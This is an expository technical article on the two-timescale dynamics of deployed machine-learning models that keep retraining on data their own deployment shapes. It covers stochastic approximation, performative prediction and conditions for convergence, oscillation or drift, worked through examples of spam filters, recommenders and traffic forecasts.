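# Two-timescale dynamics when deployed models keep learning from the environment they affect

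## A deployed model and its environment as a loop with two speeds

Many machine-learning systems keep learning after their release. A recommender, spam filter or coding assistant changes how its users behave, and the next round of training draws on the resulting data. The model and its environment (the people, markets and data sources it acts on and learns from) therefore form a feedback loop. Whether the loop settles depends on how strongly the environment reacts and on how fast the model and environment change relative to each other. Two bodies of theory are relevant. Stochastic approximation, which dates from 1951, concerns finding a root or a minimum through many small corrections based on noisy observations. Performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory dating from 2020, concerns models whose deployment changes the data they are meant to predict.

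Spam filtering shows why relative speed matters. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) describes an operator who retrains a filter every couple of hours while spammers rewrite their messages once a week. Such schedules exist in practice. The documentation for the mail server Stalwart includes a sample configuration that retrains the spam classifier every six hours, or 28 times between weekly rewrites. A spammer who finds a wording that gets past the filter gains little, because the filter will have learned from that wording before most of the week's mail arrives. If the operator instead retrains once a year, the filter stays the same through about fifty rewrites, and spammers can probe it and exploit any gaps they find for months. Game theorists would say that the ratio of the two speeds decides who leads and who follows, even if the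 software and the spammers' skill are the same in both cases.

The symbol θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and s stands for the state of the environment. A learning rule's step size sets how far the parameters move in response to one batch of data. An update changes the parameters on a training machine, and a deployment releases the changed parameters to users. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) bases its analysis on this difference, because only a deployment can shift the data. Ten thousand updates will not change how users behave unless the operator deploys the new version.

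The timescale of a process is the time it takes to get most of the way to its resting value when everything else stays fixed. A process is fast or slow only relative to another. A city that reprices its parking every quarter is slow compared with its drivers, although a quarter would be quick for a change in lending habits. Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, call such parking prices quasi-static because they change so rarely that drivers, who need a while to notice a new price and alter their routine, can treat them as fixed.

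### Four clocks

A live system has more than two speeds. Its parameters update on one schedule and the updates reach users on another, feedback arrives after a delay, and the environment responds at its own pace.

The first two clocks are easiest to see in large recommenders. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a ByteDance system in which training servers learn continuously from the stream of user actions, while separate serving servers receive the new parameters at intervals of minutes. The deployment clock varies even within one model, because the system sends out the entries for individual users and items more often than the dense layers of the network, which change more slowly. Kuaishou's live-stream advertising system, which serves more than 400 million people a day, also trains continually and synchronises periodically, according to *TAGR* (2026). *Near-Zero-Overhead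 Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes a third design, which makes small local adaptations within the hour, synchronises fully every hour, and retrains completely over days or weeks if, say, the architecture changes.

Feedback delay is separate from update frequency, because a model can update every minute and still be learning from last month's behaviour. Clicks are recorded at once, but Liu and colleagues mention users who take several days to buy an item they have seen. An operator who trains early will count some future buyers as non-buyers, while one who waits will train on stale data. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) places this trade-off at the centre of work on delayed labels. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) uses a public log of about 16 million advertising clicks from the company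 Criteo, with delays of up to 30 days, to estimate how much the labels available after a given wait reveal about whether a click will end in a purchase or other conversion. The estimate rises from 0.24 nats (a unit of information) after 12 hours to 0.52 after 30 days, out of a possible 0.53 or so. The loss in accuracy is smaller than those figures suggest. At short waits, a naive classifier trails one trained on the final labels by about 2 points of AUC, a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks cases.

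The environment can take hours or years to respond to a deployed model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) contrasts road traffic, which probably finds a new balance within hours of a change in navigation advice, with loan applicants, who learn only gradually what a bank's model rewards. Feedback to the bank is also slow, since it may wait years to see who defaults.

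All four clocks apply to Composer, Cursor's coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects user reactions, adjusts the weights, tests the result and deploys it. Most feedback comes within an hour of a suggested edit, though the team expects longer waits as the model takes on longer tasks. The fourth clock is how quickly programmers change their habits in response to a new version, and Jackson and colleagues give no figure for it.

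The designer sets the first two clocks and has partial control over the third. Nobody can make a customer buy sooner, but an operator can decide how long to wait before treating silence as a "no". The fourth is outside the designer's control. Zrnic and colleagues include this asymmetry in their model. The people affected by the platform's decisions adapt at a natural rate, and the platform estimates that rate, then chooses to update faster (which they call reactive) or slower (proactive).

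### The two equations

The smallest description of such a loop treats θ and s as single numbers on a common scale. Let s be the parameter value that would fit the environment's current data best. For a navigation service, θ could be the predicted length of a trip and s its actual average length, both measured as minutes above or below the usual. The loop is then

θ' = a(s − θ)

s' = b(kθ − s)

where the prime denotes the rate of change over time. In the first equation, s − θ is the gap between what current data would justify and what the model has learned, and the speed a is the rate at which training closes it. With s held fixed, the model covers about 63 per cent of the gap in a time of 1/a, so 1/a serves as its timescale. The second equation has the same shape. If the model stayed at θ for good, the environment would come to rest at kθ, and it approaches that value at speed b, with timescale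 1/b. Zero on this scale is the point where both sides can rest.

The speed a depends on the step size and on how often the designer updates and deploys the model. For a model trained on squared error, one update with step size η moves the parameter by η(s − θ) on average. A hundred updates a day with a step size of 0.01 therefore give a speed of roughly 1 per day, provided that each update also reaches users. If the operator deploys once a month, the model users see changes only once a month, however often it is trained.

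Response strength, k, measures how far the environment eventually moves when the model moves by one unit. Its sign matters as much as its size. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give an example of each sign. When a video site's model predicts that a visitor will like a clip, the site displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. The prediction helps to fulfil itself, so k is positive. When a traffic service forecasts an empty road, it sends drivers there and the road fills, so k is negative. Spammers also make k negative, because they use a telltale phrase less as a filter gives it more weight, and the next batch of mail then justifies less weight on that phrase. Real models have many parameters. For the linear case, Ray and colleagues write the data as a fixed random part plus a matrix times the decision, and this matrix takes the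 place of k.

The simplified equations use one speed b for a whole population, whereas *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) considers groups that hear of a new model at different times, so that some react to the current version and others to one several versions old. The paper also allows for environments that flip between two states even while the model stays the same, which the pair of equations rules out. The equations also have no term for feedback delay and assume that the model receives the current value of s.

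Many systems retrain in rounds, which calls for a second version of the loop. In each round the operator retrains the model fully, so that θ takes the last value of s, and the environment then moves a share δ (delta) of the way to kθ:

new θ = old s

new s = old s + δ(k × new θ − old s)

Brown and colleagues apply this rule to whole data distributions, and Ray and colleagues suggest reading δ as the share of the population that becomes aware of the current model in each round. If δ is 0.2 and the model stays fixed, the environment covers 67 per cent of the distance in five rounds and 89 per cent in ten. The original theory of performative prediction corresponds to δ = 1, where the environment responds fully before the next retraining. It describes that response with a distribution map, which gives the data distribution that results from deploying a given model but does not specify how long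 the response takes.

### Convergence, oscillation and drift

Substituting the first rule into the second shows that every round multiplies s by the same factor, 1 − δ(1 − k). The table shows five combinations of δ and k, each starting from s = 10.

| k | δ | Factor per round | s over the first rounds | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 10, 7.5, 5.6, 4.2, 3.2 | convergence |
| −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.3, 0.6 | oscillation that dies out |
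| −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.8, 50.6 | oscillation that grows |
| −1.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.3, 0.6 | convergence |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3, 14.6 | drift |

Convergence means that the model and environment approach a resting point and stay there. At that point, retraining changes nothing because the model already fits the data its own deployment produces. The literature calls such a model a stable point.

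Oscillation is repeated overshooting around the resting point. A travel-time example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues oscillates under full retraining. Each minute the forecast falls below the usual time draws in more drivers and lengthens the real trip by some fraction of a minute. Suppose the usual trip takes 30 minutes and the fraction is one half. A forecast of 20 minutes produces a trip of 35. The service retrains and predicts 35, drivers stay away, and the trip takes 27.5 minutes; the next one takes 31.25. The loop oscillates while converging to 30 minutes. The third and fourth rows of the table have the same response strength but opposite outcomes, because the wild swings disappear when only a fifth of the response arrives between retrainings. Overshoots can also occur in the smooth equations, but they always shrink.

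Drift is sustained movement of the model and environment in one direction, with no pull back to the starting point. It requires a reinforcing response of at least full strength (k ≥ 1). At exactly k = 1, a disturbance moves the model and environment to a new position and they stay there, so repeated disturbances can carry them any distance. Above 1, each round moves them further in the same direction.

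In a worked example from Brown and colleagues, a small parameter change turns convergence into drift. The outcome in each round equals 1, plus ε times the previous outcome, plus ε times the model's current prediction, and the operator always retrains on the latest outcome. With ε at 0.4 and a starting outcome of 1, the outcomes run 1.8, 2.44, 2.95 and level off at 5. With ε at 0.6, they run 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep growing. In this second case, a one-unit change in the prediction moves the outcome by only 0.6 within a single round, but if the prediction then stays fixed, the outcome eventually moves by 0.6/(1 − 0.6), or 1.5 units. An estimate of k from one round would therefore fall below the threshold of 1 when the true value is above it.

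### Change that the model causes and change that it does not

So far every movement in s has come from the model. Real data also shift with the seasons, with policy and with markets. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, call the self-caused part endogenous and the outside part exogenous, and write the data distribution in round t as a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

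Here D(θ) is the response to the model, P_t is a distribution that the model does not affect, and α_t, between 0 and 1, is the outside share. In the two-equation loop, a constant outside share α changes the environment's resting value from kθ to (1 − α)kθ + αp, where p is the value that the outside data alone would justify. This reduces the strength of the feedback from k to (1 − α)k. A loop with k = 1.2 drifts, but if a quarter of its data come from outside, the effective strength is 0.9 and the loop converges.

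When the stable point moves, repeated retraining can incur more loss than always staying at the current stable point. Lee and Zrnic prove that this extra loss stays within a bound that grows with the total distance the point moves. Retraining on recent data works well when the outside trend is slow and badly when there are rapid, unpredictable swings. Even a steady trend leaves a gap. For example, if outside forces alone push s upward by one unit a week and the model closes gaps at a rate of 0.5 per week, the model settles two units behind.

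Changes caused by the model and changes from outside can look alike in a log of past data. Liu and colleagues designed Monolith to keep up with users whose interests may shift from one minute to the next. They treat those shifts as a property of the users, though some could be reactions to earlier recommendations. Freezing the model helps separate the two causes, because outside change continues while model-caused change stops once the environment has finished responding to the frozen version. If people take months to adapt, a freeze of a few weeks will make feedback look like an outside trend.

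## Two-timescale stochastic approximation: how a fast process is separated from a slow one

The two equations in the first section contain no noise, but an operator never observes s directly. The operator sees single clicks, trips or messages that scatter around the value s describes, and training moves the parameters a little after each batch. Two-timescale stochastic approximation covers two noisy processes that affect each other and change at different speeds, and its theorems give conditions under which one can study them separately.

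### Finding a root from noisy observations

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experimenter who can choose a level x, run a trial and record a noisy response. The average response rises with x, but the experimenter does not know the formula for it and wants the level at which it equals a given target. One example is the dose of a drug to which half of all subjects respond, when each trial reveals only whether one subject responded. Their rule is

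x_{n+1} = x_n + α_n (target − response)

where n counts the trials and α_n is the step size (α stood for the outside share of the data in the first section). Suppose that the first dose is 10 milligrams, the target is one half and the step size is 4/n. If the first subject responds, which counts as 1, the next dose is 10 + 4 × (0.5 − 1) = 8. If the second does not, the dose goes up to 9, and if the third does, it falls to 8.3. The corrections get smaller as the trials go on.

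The step sizes must meet two conditions. Their sum must be infinite, because otherwise x could travel only a limited distance and might stop short of the root. The sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise dies away. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meets both conditions. Its first million terms add up to about 14.4, but the sum grows without limit. The sum of the squares never exceeds 1.65. A constant step size violates the second condition, and a step size of 1/n² violates the first.

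The proof tracks the expected squared distance between x and the root. At each step, noise increases this distance by an amount of order α_n², and the pull toward the root reduces it by an amount of order α_n. Because the squared step sizes have a finite sum, noise can add only a limited amount over the whole run. The pull continues as long as any distance remains, and the step sizes have an infinite sum, so the distance must shrink to zero.

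Many later proofs compare the recursion with an ordinary differential equation. In this comparison, time is the sum of the step sizes, so 100 steps of 0.01 make one unit of time. Suppose the average correction is 1 and the noise in each observation has a standard deviation of 1. Over one unit of time, the average corrections add up to 100 × 0.01 = 1, while the noise partly cancels and its total has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. With steps of 0.0001, one unit of time takes 10,000 steps. The average corrections still add up to 1, but the standard deviation of the total noise falls to 0.01. As the steps shrink, the path of x therefore approaches a solution of x' = h(x), where h(x) is the average correction at x. If every solution of that equation converges to the same resting point, so does the recursion, provided it stays bounded.

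### Freezing the slow process

The two-timescale version has two coupled recursions:

x_{n+1} = x_n + α_n (f(x_n, y_n) + noise)

y_{n+1} = y_n + β_n (g(x_n, y_n) + noise)

Here x is the fast variable, y is the slow one, and the ratio β_n/α_n tends to zero. For example, if α_n = n^−0.6 and β_n = 1/n, the ratio is 0.16 after a hundred steps and 0.004 after a million. For the frequently retrained spam filter in the first section, x would be the model θ and y would be the environment s. For a credit model that a bank replaces every few years, the roles could be reversed.

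Borkar's *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (1997) reduces this pair to two simpler problems. The first treats the slow variable y as constant. If time is measured by summing the fast step sizes α_n, y moves at a speed proportional to β_n/α_n. This ratio tends to zero, so y hardly changes over any fixed interval of that time, and the fast variable x follows x' = f(x, y) with y constant.

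The second step is to let the fast variable reach its resting value. This depends on the value at which y was frozen, so we write it as λ(y).

The third step switches to a clock that adds up the slow step sizes. Each unit on this clock contains more and more fast time, so x has ever longer to return to λ(y) after each small movement of y. One can therefore substitute λ(y) for x in the slow equation, which leaves an equation in y alone:

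y' = g(λ(y), y)

If this reduced equation always ends at one resting point y*, the two recursions converge to λ(y*) and y* with probability one.

When the model is the fast process in the first section's loop, it settles at θ = s for any fixed s. Substituting this into the environment's equation gives s' = b(k − 1)s, so s returns to zero if the response strength k is below 1. When the environment is fast instead, s settles at kθ, and the reduced equation θ' = a(k − 1)θ gives the same condition. In this simple pair, the relative speeds affect the path the loop takes but not whether it settles. The environment's equation includes a −s term that pulls s toward zero, which a later example removes.

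An operator could also apply the argument literally by holding the slow variable still until the fast one settles, updating the slow one once, and repeating. Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Convergence Rate of Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, call this method sound but note that it needs longer and longer waits between updates. With two step sizes, both processes can run all the time.

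*N-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (Deb and Bhatnagar, 2021) extends the argument to any number of coupled recursions and proves convergence. The procedure starts with the fastest variable. One holds all the others fixed, substitutes the value at which the fastest settles into the remaining equations, and repeats with the next fastest. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms need three timescales. The fastest recursion estimates how good the current behaviour is, the middle one improves the behaviour, and the slowest adjusts the penalty for breaking a constraint. Each step size must become negligible relative to the next faster one, so a system with four timescales has three ratios that must tend to zero.

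### The premises and a deployed system

Borkar's theorem requires that β_n/α_n tend to zero and that each sequence of step sizes meet the two conditions from 1951. A system that has to keep up with change has good reason to violate these conditions. A model that averages all its past data equally has a step size of 1/n. If the true value shifted after a year of operation, the model would take another 1.7 years to close 63 per cent of the gap. A constant step size keeps the model responsive but leaves permanent noise in its estimates. With a step size of 0.01, an estimate of average trip length keeps fluctuating around the true value, with a standard deviation about 7 per cent as large as that of individual trip lengths.

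The environment's step size is a harder problem because mathematicians developed the theory for algorithms in which a programmer picks both step-size sequences. Users and spammers adapt at their own pace, and nothing makes that pace fall on a schedule. If the operator also keeps the model's step size constant, the ratio of the two speeds stays the same. If the operator shrinks the model's steps as the 1951 conditions require, the model slows down while the people do not, so a model that started out faster eventually becomes the slower side.

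A fixed ratio can still work. Konda and Tsitsiklis prove that their results for linear recursions also hold when the ratio converges to a small positive number. How small it must be depends on f and g, which are usually unknown, so they describe a vanishing ratio as the safe choice. Chen, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Convergence Rate in Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with State (Time)-Dependence*, cite work in which stricter conditions on f and g allow a fixed ratio.

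The next premise is that, for every frozen value of y, the fast equation has exactly one resting point λ(y), which x reaches from any starting position. The resting point must also move by at most a fixed multiple of any change in y, so it cannot jump suddenly. A linear model trained on squared error generally meets these conditions, since fixed data have one best fit, but a neural network can come to rest at many different parameter settings. Among environments, road traffic may meet them if drivers always settle into the same new balance. The environments that Brown and colleagues allow for, which flip between two states under an unchanged model, have no resting point to substitute into the slow equation. Other environments have several, a case covered in the later section on drift. The reduced slow equation must also have a single resting point, which in the two-equation loop means that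 k must be below 1.

The third premise is that x and y stay bounded. Borkar's original theorem assumes this, and proving it can be hard. *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Borkar and Meyn, 2000) gives a test for a single recursion, based on how the differential equation behaves when its variable is very large. For example, if x in x' = 5 − 2x is measured in units of a million, the constant 5 becomes negligible and the equation is practically x' = −2x, which brings x back towards zero from large values. Deb and Bhatnagar, among others, later extended the test to two and more timescales. *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Vidyasagar, 2026) points out that the test cannot be passed if the corrections grow more slowly than the distance from the root, because they become negligible relative to that distance. Training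 code that clips large gradients has this property, because no single correction can exceed a limit.

Deployed systems often have other bounds. A click rate cannot exceed 1, and an operator can confine parameters to a fixed range. These limits keep values from growing indefinitely, but the loop can still cycle forever or get stuck at the edge of the range.

The last premise is that the noise in the next observation averages zero, given everything that has happened so far, and that its variance is at most a constant plus a multiple of the squared size of x and y. User data often violate the zero-average condition. Someone who has watched three cooking clips this evening is likely to watch a fourth, so the error in one batch helps to predict the error in the next. Mathematicians model this dependence with a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends on its current one.

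Karmakar and Bhatnagar (2015), in *Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Controlled Markov noise*, proved convergence with controlled Markov noise in both recursions. "Controlled" means that x and y can influence how the chain moves, as recommendations influence what a user watches next. Their proof assumes that x and y stay bounded. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove both boundedness and convergence under Markovian noise, without confining the variables to a preset range. Most earlier proofs limited the size of the fast variable by the current size of the slow one, which is too strict here. Mahadevan and colleagues limit it by the largest value the slow variable has taken so far, which is enough for their proof. Their chain must have a single long-run distribution,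 and the model can reshape users' habits only through the slow variable, so the result suits habits that carry over from day to day better than habits that the model reshapes.

Noise can also be consistently biased in one direction. For example, an operator who counts slow buyers as non-buyers will underestimate sales in every batch. Vidyasagar's theorem allows for some bias in the observations and for variances that grow over time. Its proof returns to the 1951 approach of tracking an energy-like quantity, which here grows with the distance of both variables from equilibrium, and shows that the expected decrease outweighs what noise and bias can add. The proof therefore establishes boundedness instead of assuming it. However, it requires a stronger assumption about the noise-free system, whose pull toward equilibrium must grow in proportion to distance, so this theorem does not cover clipped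 corrections either. If an operator's bias never fades, the recursion will converge to the root of the biased equation, and no theorem of this kind can guarantee convergence to the correct root.

### An environment that grows unless the model checks it

The gap between a vanishing ratio and a fixed one matters most when the environment has no pull of its own toward rest. Suppose that a new type of spam spreads because its senders copy one another, and only the filter holds it back. Let s be the amount of this spam above its usual level and θ the strength of the filter's response on the same scale. With time in weeks, the loop is

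θ' = r(s − θ)

s' = 2s − 3θ

If the filter did not react, the spam would grow at a rate of 2 per week and double every two and a half days. The spam shrinks only while θ is greater than two thirds of s. The filter's speed is r, so its timescale is 1/r weeks.

Borkar's recipe starts by holding s fixed, in which case the filter settles at θ = s. Substituting this into the second equation gives s' = 2s − 3s = −s, so the spam should die out with a timescale of one week. Each equation has a single stable resting point, as the theorem requires.

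The full system behaves this way only if r is greater than 2. A standard test for two linear equations has two conditions. The sum of the variables' direct effects on their own rates of change, here −r + 2, must be negative, which requires r > 2. The determinant of the four coefficients, here (−r × 2) − (r × −3) = r, must be positive, which is always true. The table shows the results for several speeds.

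| r | Behaviour of the full system |
|---|---|
| 1 | swings that grow about 38-fold in each cycle of 7.3 weeks |
| 2 | swings of constant size, with a cycle of 4.4 weeks |
| 3 | swings that shrink by 85 per cent in each cycle of 3.8 weeks |
| 10 | no cycles; the spam eventually dies out at a rate of 1.55 per week |
| 100 | no cycles; the spam eventually dies out at a rate of 1.03 per week |

At r = 100 the result is close to the rate of 1 that the reduced equation predicts. At r = 1 the reduced equation predicts the wrong outcome. Suppose one unit of the new spam appears before the filter has learned anything about it. While the filter catches up, the spam grows, peaking at 4.3 units after about 13 days. By then the filter is strong enough to reduce the spam, but it keeps tightening because it is still learning from the period of heavy spam. The spam falls far below its usual level, the filter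 relaxes too late, and the next wave is larger. A filter with r = 10 stops the same outbreak at 1.1 units. In reality the number of senders and messages would eventually limit the swings, but the linear equations omit this limit.

The threshold does not depend on how strongly the filter suppresses spam. Replacing the 3 in the second equation with 30 changes the reduced equation to s' = −28s, which looks much safer. The full system still needs r > 2, because the filter's speed must exceed the rate at which the spam grows when left alone. An operator who sees only that a fully trained filter suppresses the spam therefore cannot tell whether the filter is fast enough.

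Vidyasagar mentions the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where some pairs of equations are unstable at equal speeds and become stable once one side is fast enough. The required speed can be hard to calculate for nonlinear systems, and the available guarantees are conservative. *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Doan, 2020) gives an explicit upper limit on β/α in terms of how strongly each side returns to rest and how sensitive the slow side is to changes in either variable. For the spam example the limit is one sixth, so the guarantee requires a filter speed of at least 6, three times the true threshold.

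The shrinking step sizes that guarantee convergence to a fixed root would make a stable loop unstable here, because the spammers do not slow down with the filter. A filter that weights all past mail equally has a speed of 1/t per week after t weeks, however many updates it makes each day. Its speed therefore falls below 2 per week after three and a half days.

### How quickly the slow side converges

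A limit theorem does not give the size of the error after a given number of steps, which is usually measured as the expected squared distance from the resting point. In the linear case, Konda and Tsitsiklis show that this error is eventually proportional to α_n for the fast variable and to β_n for the slow one. With α_n = n^−0.6 and β_n = 1/n, the errors after a million steps are on the order of 0.00025 for the fast variable and 0.000001 for the slow one. If the ratio β_n/α_n tends to zero, the choice of α_n does not affect the slow variable's long-run error, which is as small as it would be if the fast equation were solved exactly at every step.

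Both step-size schedules affect how the variables behave before they converge. According to Konda and Tsitsiklis, large fast steps can make the fast variable unstable or cause it to oscillate widely, while a large ratio β_n/α_n can prolong the initial phase. The slow steps must also not be too small. If the slow variable's pull toward equilibrium has strength 1 and its step size is 0.1/n, the initial error shrinks only as n^−0.1, and about a quarter of it remains after a million steps. For slow steps of the form β_0/n, the product of β_0 and the strength of the pull must exceed one half.

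Results for nonlinear recursions came more slowly. *Convergence rate and averaging of nonlinear two-time-scale stochastic approximation algorithms* establishes a long-run rate and shows that averaging each variable's values over time lets both variables converge at the best possible speed. According to Doan, that analysis relies on both functions being nearly linear close to the solution. Doan drops this condition and proves a bound of order n^−2/3 that holds at finite times. After a million steps that is 0.0001, a hundred times the linear figure. Siddharth Chandak later improved the bound to n^−a for fast steps of size n^−a, where a is between one half and 1 (and unrelated to the training speed a in the first section), and conjectured that no better bound was possible in general. When observations are unbiased and have bounded variance, Vidyasagar's theorem gives a rate faster than n^−η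 for every η below 1.

A value of a close to 1 makes Chandak's bound almost as good as the linear rate, but it also makes the two timescales separate more slowly. With β_n = 1/n, the fast side is only n^(1−a) times as fast as the slow one. If the spam example used these step sizes with a = 0.6, the filter would be more than twice as fast as the slow side from the sixth step onward. With a = 0.95, that would take more than a million steps, and the swings would grow in the meantime. Both schedules satisfy the theorem, since the ratio of the slow step size to the fast one goes to zero in each case.

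Chen and colleagues show that the error falls faster than Doan's bound if the variance of the noise shrinks as the variables approach their targets, and exponentially if the variance is proportional to the squared distance from those targets. The noise can shrink this way when a model has enough parameters to fit its data perfectly. This is less plausible for human behaviour, since two drivers on the same route will take different times even when the forecast of the average is exactly right.

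### How curvature turns fast noise into slow bias

*Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Sarkar and Aggarwal, June 2026) established what separates the linear rate from the slower one. It writes X for the distance between the fast variable and its current resting value, and splits the effect of X on the slow variable into a part proportional to X and a remainder. The remainder is at most of order |X|^(1+ρ), where ρ lies between 0 and 1. For example, ρ = 0 for a remainder like |X|, which has a sharp corner at zero, and ρ = 1 for a smooth one like X².

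Suppose X is +0.1 half of the time and −0.1 the other half. The proportional part pushes the slow variable up and down equally, so it cancels over time. The remainder |X| is 0.1 in both cases, so it always pushes in the same direction and averaging cannot remove it. The remainder X² also pushes in one direction, but by only 0.01. In a navigation service, X might be the forecast error and the slow variable the share of drivers who trust the forecast. If a forecast that is five minutes too long reduces trust as much as one that is five minutes too short, the effects of symmetric errors do not cancel, and drivers lose trust even in a forecast that is right on average.

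The size of this bias follows from the step size. Noise keeps the fast variable at a typical distance of √α_n from its resting value, which is n^−a/2. The remainder is therefore of order n^−a(1+ρ)/2, and squaring it gives its share of the slow error. With slow steps of order 1/n, the total is at most of order

n^−1 + n^−a(1+ρ)

The first term is the ordinary noise of the slow process. The second dominates if a(1 + ρ) is less than 1.

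For a = 0.6 and ρ = 0, the second term after a million steps is 10^−3.6, or about 0.00025. For ρ = 1 it is 10^−7.2, so the first term dominates and the total is about 0.000001. Ignoring constant factors, the squared error is about 240 times larger with the sharp corner (ρ = 0) than with the smooth curve (ρ = 1). The recursion with the corner would need ten billion steps to reduce the error to one millionth. At a = 0.6, the first term dominates once ρ exceeds 2/3, so the slow side can reach the linear rate even if it is nonlinear.

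Sarkar and Aggarwal also prove that the upper bound cannot be improved in general. They construct an example with one fast and one slow variable, normally distributed noise and a remainder proportional to |X|^(1+ρ), in which the slow variable's error is at least of the same order as the bound. The error can be smaller in particular systems. If the remainder has opposite signs for positive and negative X, as X³ does, its effects may cancel, as those of the proportional part do.

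The lower bound applies to the plain update, and a modified one can beat it. The modification keeps a running estimate M of the average remainder:

M_{n+1} = M_n + γ_n (R(X_n) − M_n)

Here R(X_n) is the remainder at step n, and γ_n is a third step size, smaller than the fast one and larger than the slow one. For a = 0.6 and ρ = 0, γ_n could be n^−0.7. M then changes slowly enough to average out the fast noise but quickly enough to be accurate by the time the slow variable has moved. Subtracting M from each slow update restores the n^−1 rate for every ρ from 0 to 1.

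The correction requires someone who can observe the remainder and edit the slow update. Sarkar and Aggarwal prove that it works in a simplified model where the remainder is observable. In general, the remainder has to be inferred from the difference between what the slow process does and what it would do if the fast process were at rest, and the fast process's resting value is usually unknown. When people are the slow side, an operator cannot subtract a term from the way they change their minds. The correction is more promising when the model is the slow side, though the operator would still have to estimate where the users would settle.

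A constant step size makes the bias permanent. If α stays at 0.01, the fast variable remains at a typical distance of order 0.1 from rest, and the steady push on the slow variable is of order 0.1 with a sharp corner and 0.01 with a smooth curve. Cutting the step size to a quarter would halve the push with a sharp corner and quarter it with a smooth curve. It would also make the model learn four times more slowly at the same update frequency. In an environment like the spam example, a filter's r would then drop from 6 to 1.5, and the filter would lose control.

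## When repeated retraining converges, and how long to wait between deployments

The methods in the last section adjust a model in many small steps, which limits how far any one batch of data can move it. Many operators instead gather recent data, fit the model to them completely, deploy the result and repeat. Full retraining doesn't limit how far the model moves each time, so whether it converges depends on how much a deployment shifts the data and how much the shifted data then change the next fit.

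### Stable points and performative optima

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues founded the theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their distribution map D takes any model parameters θ to the data distribution D(θ) that results from deploying the model. The model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ).

A stable point is a model θ_S that has the lowest loss of all models on the data from D(θ_S), so retraining leaves it unchanged. A performative optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk. Finding one requires evaluating each candidate on the data that the candidate itself would produce.

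Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)x. Let μ and ε both be 0.2. When x is +1, a model with θ = 0.25 forecasts 75 per cent, and the true probability is 70 + 5 = 75 per cent. These match, so θ = 0.25 is the stable point, given by μ/(1 − ε).

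The optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third. That model forecasts 83 per cent when the true probability is 77 per cent, yet its average squared error is 0.1833, against 0.1875 at the stable point. Its exaggerated forecasts push the coin further from 50:50, and a more biased coin is easier to predict. Retraining undoes the exaggeration, moving θ from 0.333 to 0.267, then to 0.253, and on towards 0.25.

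A lower performative risk is not always better for the people affected. A bank whose high interest rates cause defaults could reduce its prediction error by making risky customers more certain to default. A stable model can also predict badly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites worst cases in which the stable point has the highest performative risk of any model.

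Perdomo and colleagues prove that such cases cannot arise when feedback is weak and the loss is strongly curved. Every stable point then lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum, where L limits how steeply the loss can change, ε measures the strength of the feedback and γ measures the curvature of the loss. Stability is also easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an operator can confirm stability by retraining once on data from a single deployment, whereas confirming an optimum requires knowing how every other model would have performed after its own deployment.

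### The convergence condition

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three constants.

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution changes by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss. When the parameters move by one unit, the gradient (the slope of the loss) changes by at least γ.
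- The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient can change. When a data point or the parameters move by one unit, the gradient changes by at most β.

Suppose two versions of a model are a distance d apart. Their deployments produce data at most εd apart. The average gradient is zero at the best fit to the first data set, but at the same parameters on the second data set it can be as large as βεd. Retraining on the second data set moves the parameters by at most βεd/γ to bring the gradient back to zero, because each unit of movement changes the gradient by at least γ. Retraining both versions therefore multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ.

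If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, so any two starting models get closer with every retraining and converge to the same stable point. With a factor of 0.5, ten retrainings cut the distance to that point about a thousandfold.

For a single parameter and squared loss, β equals γ and ε is the absolute value of the response strength k, so the condition is that k lies between −1 and 1. This matches the first section's table for environments that respond fully in each round.

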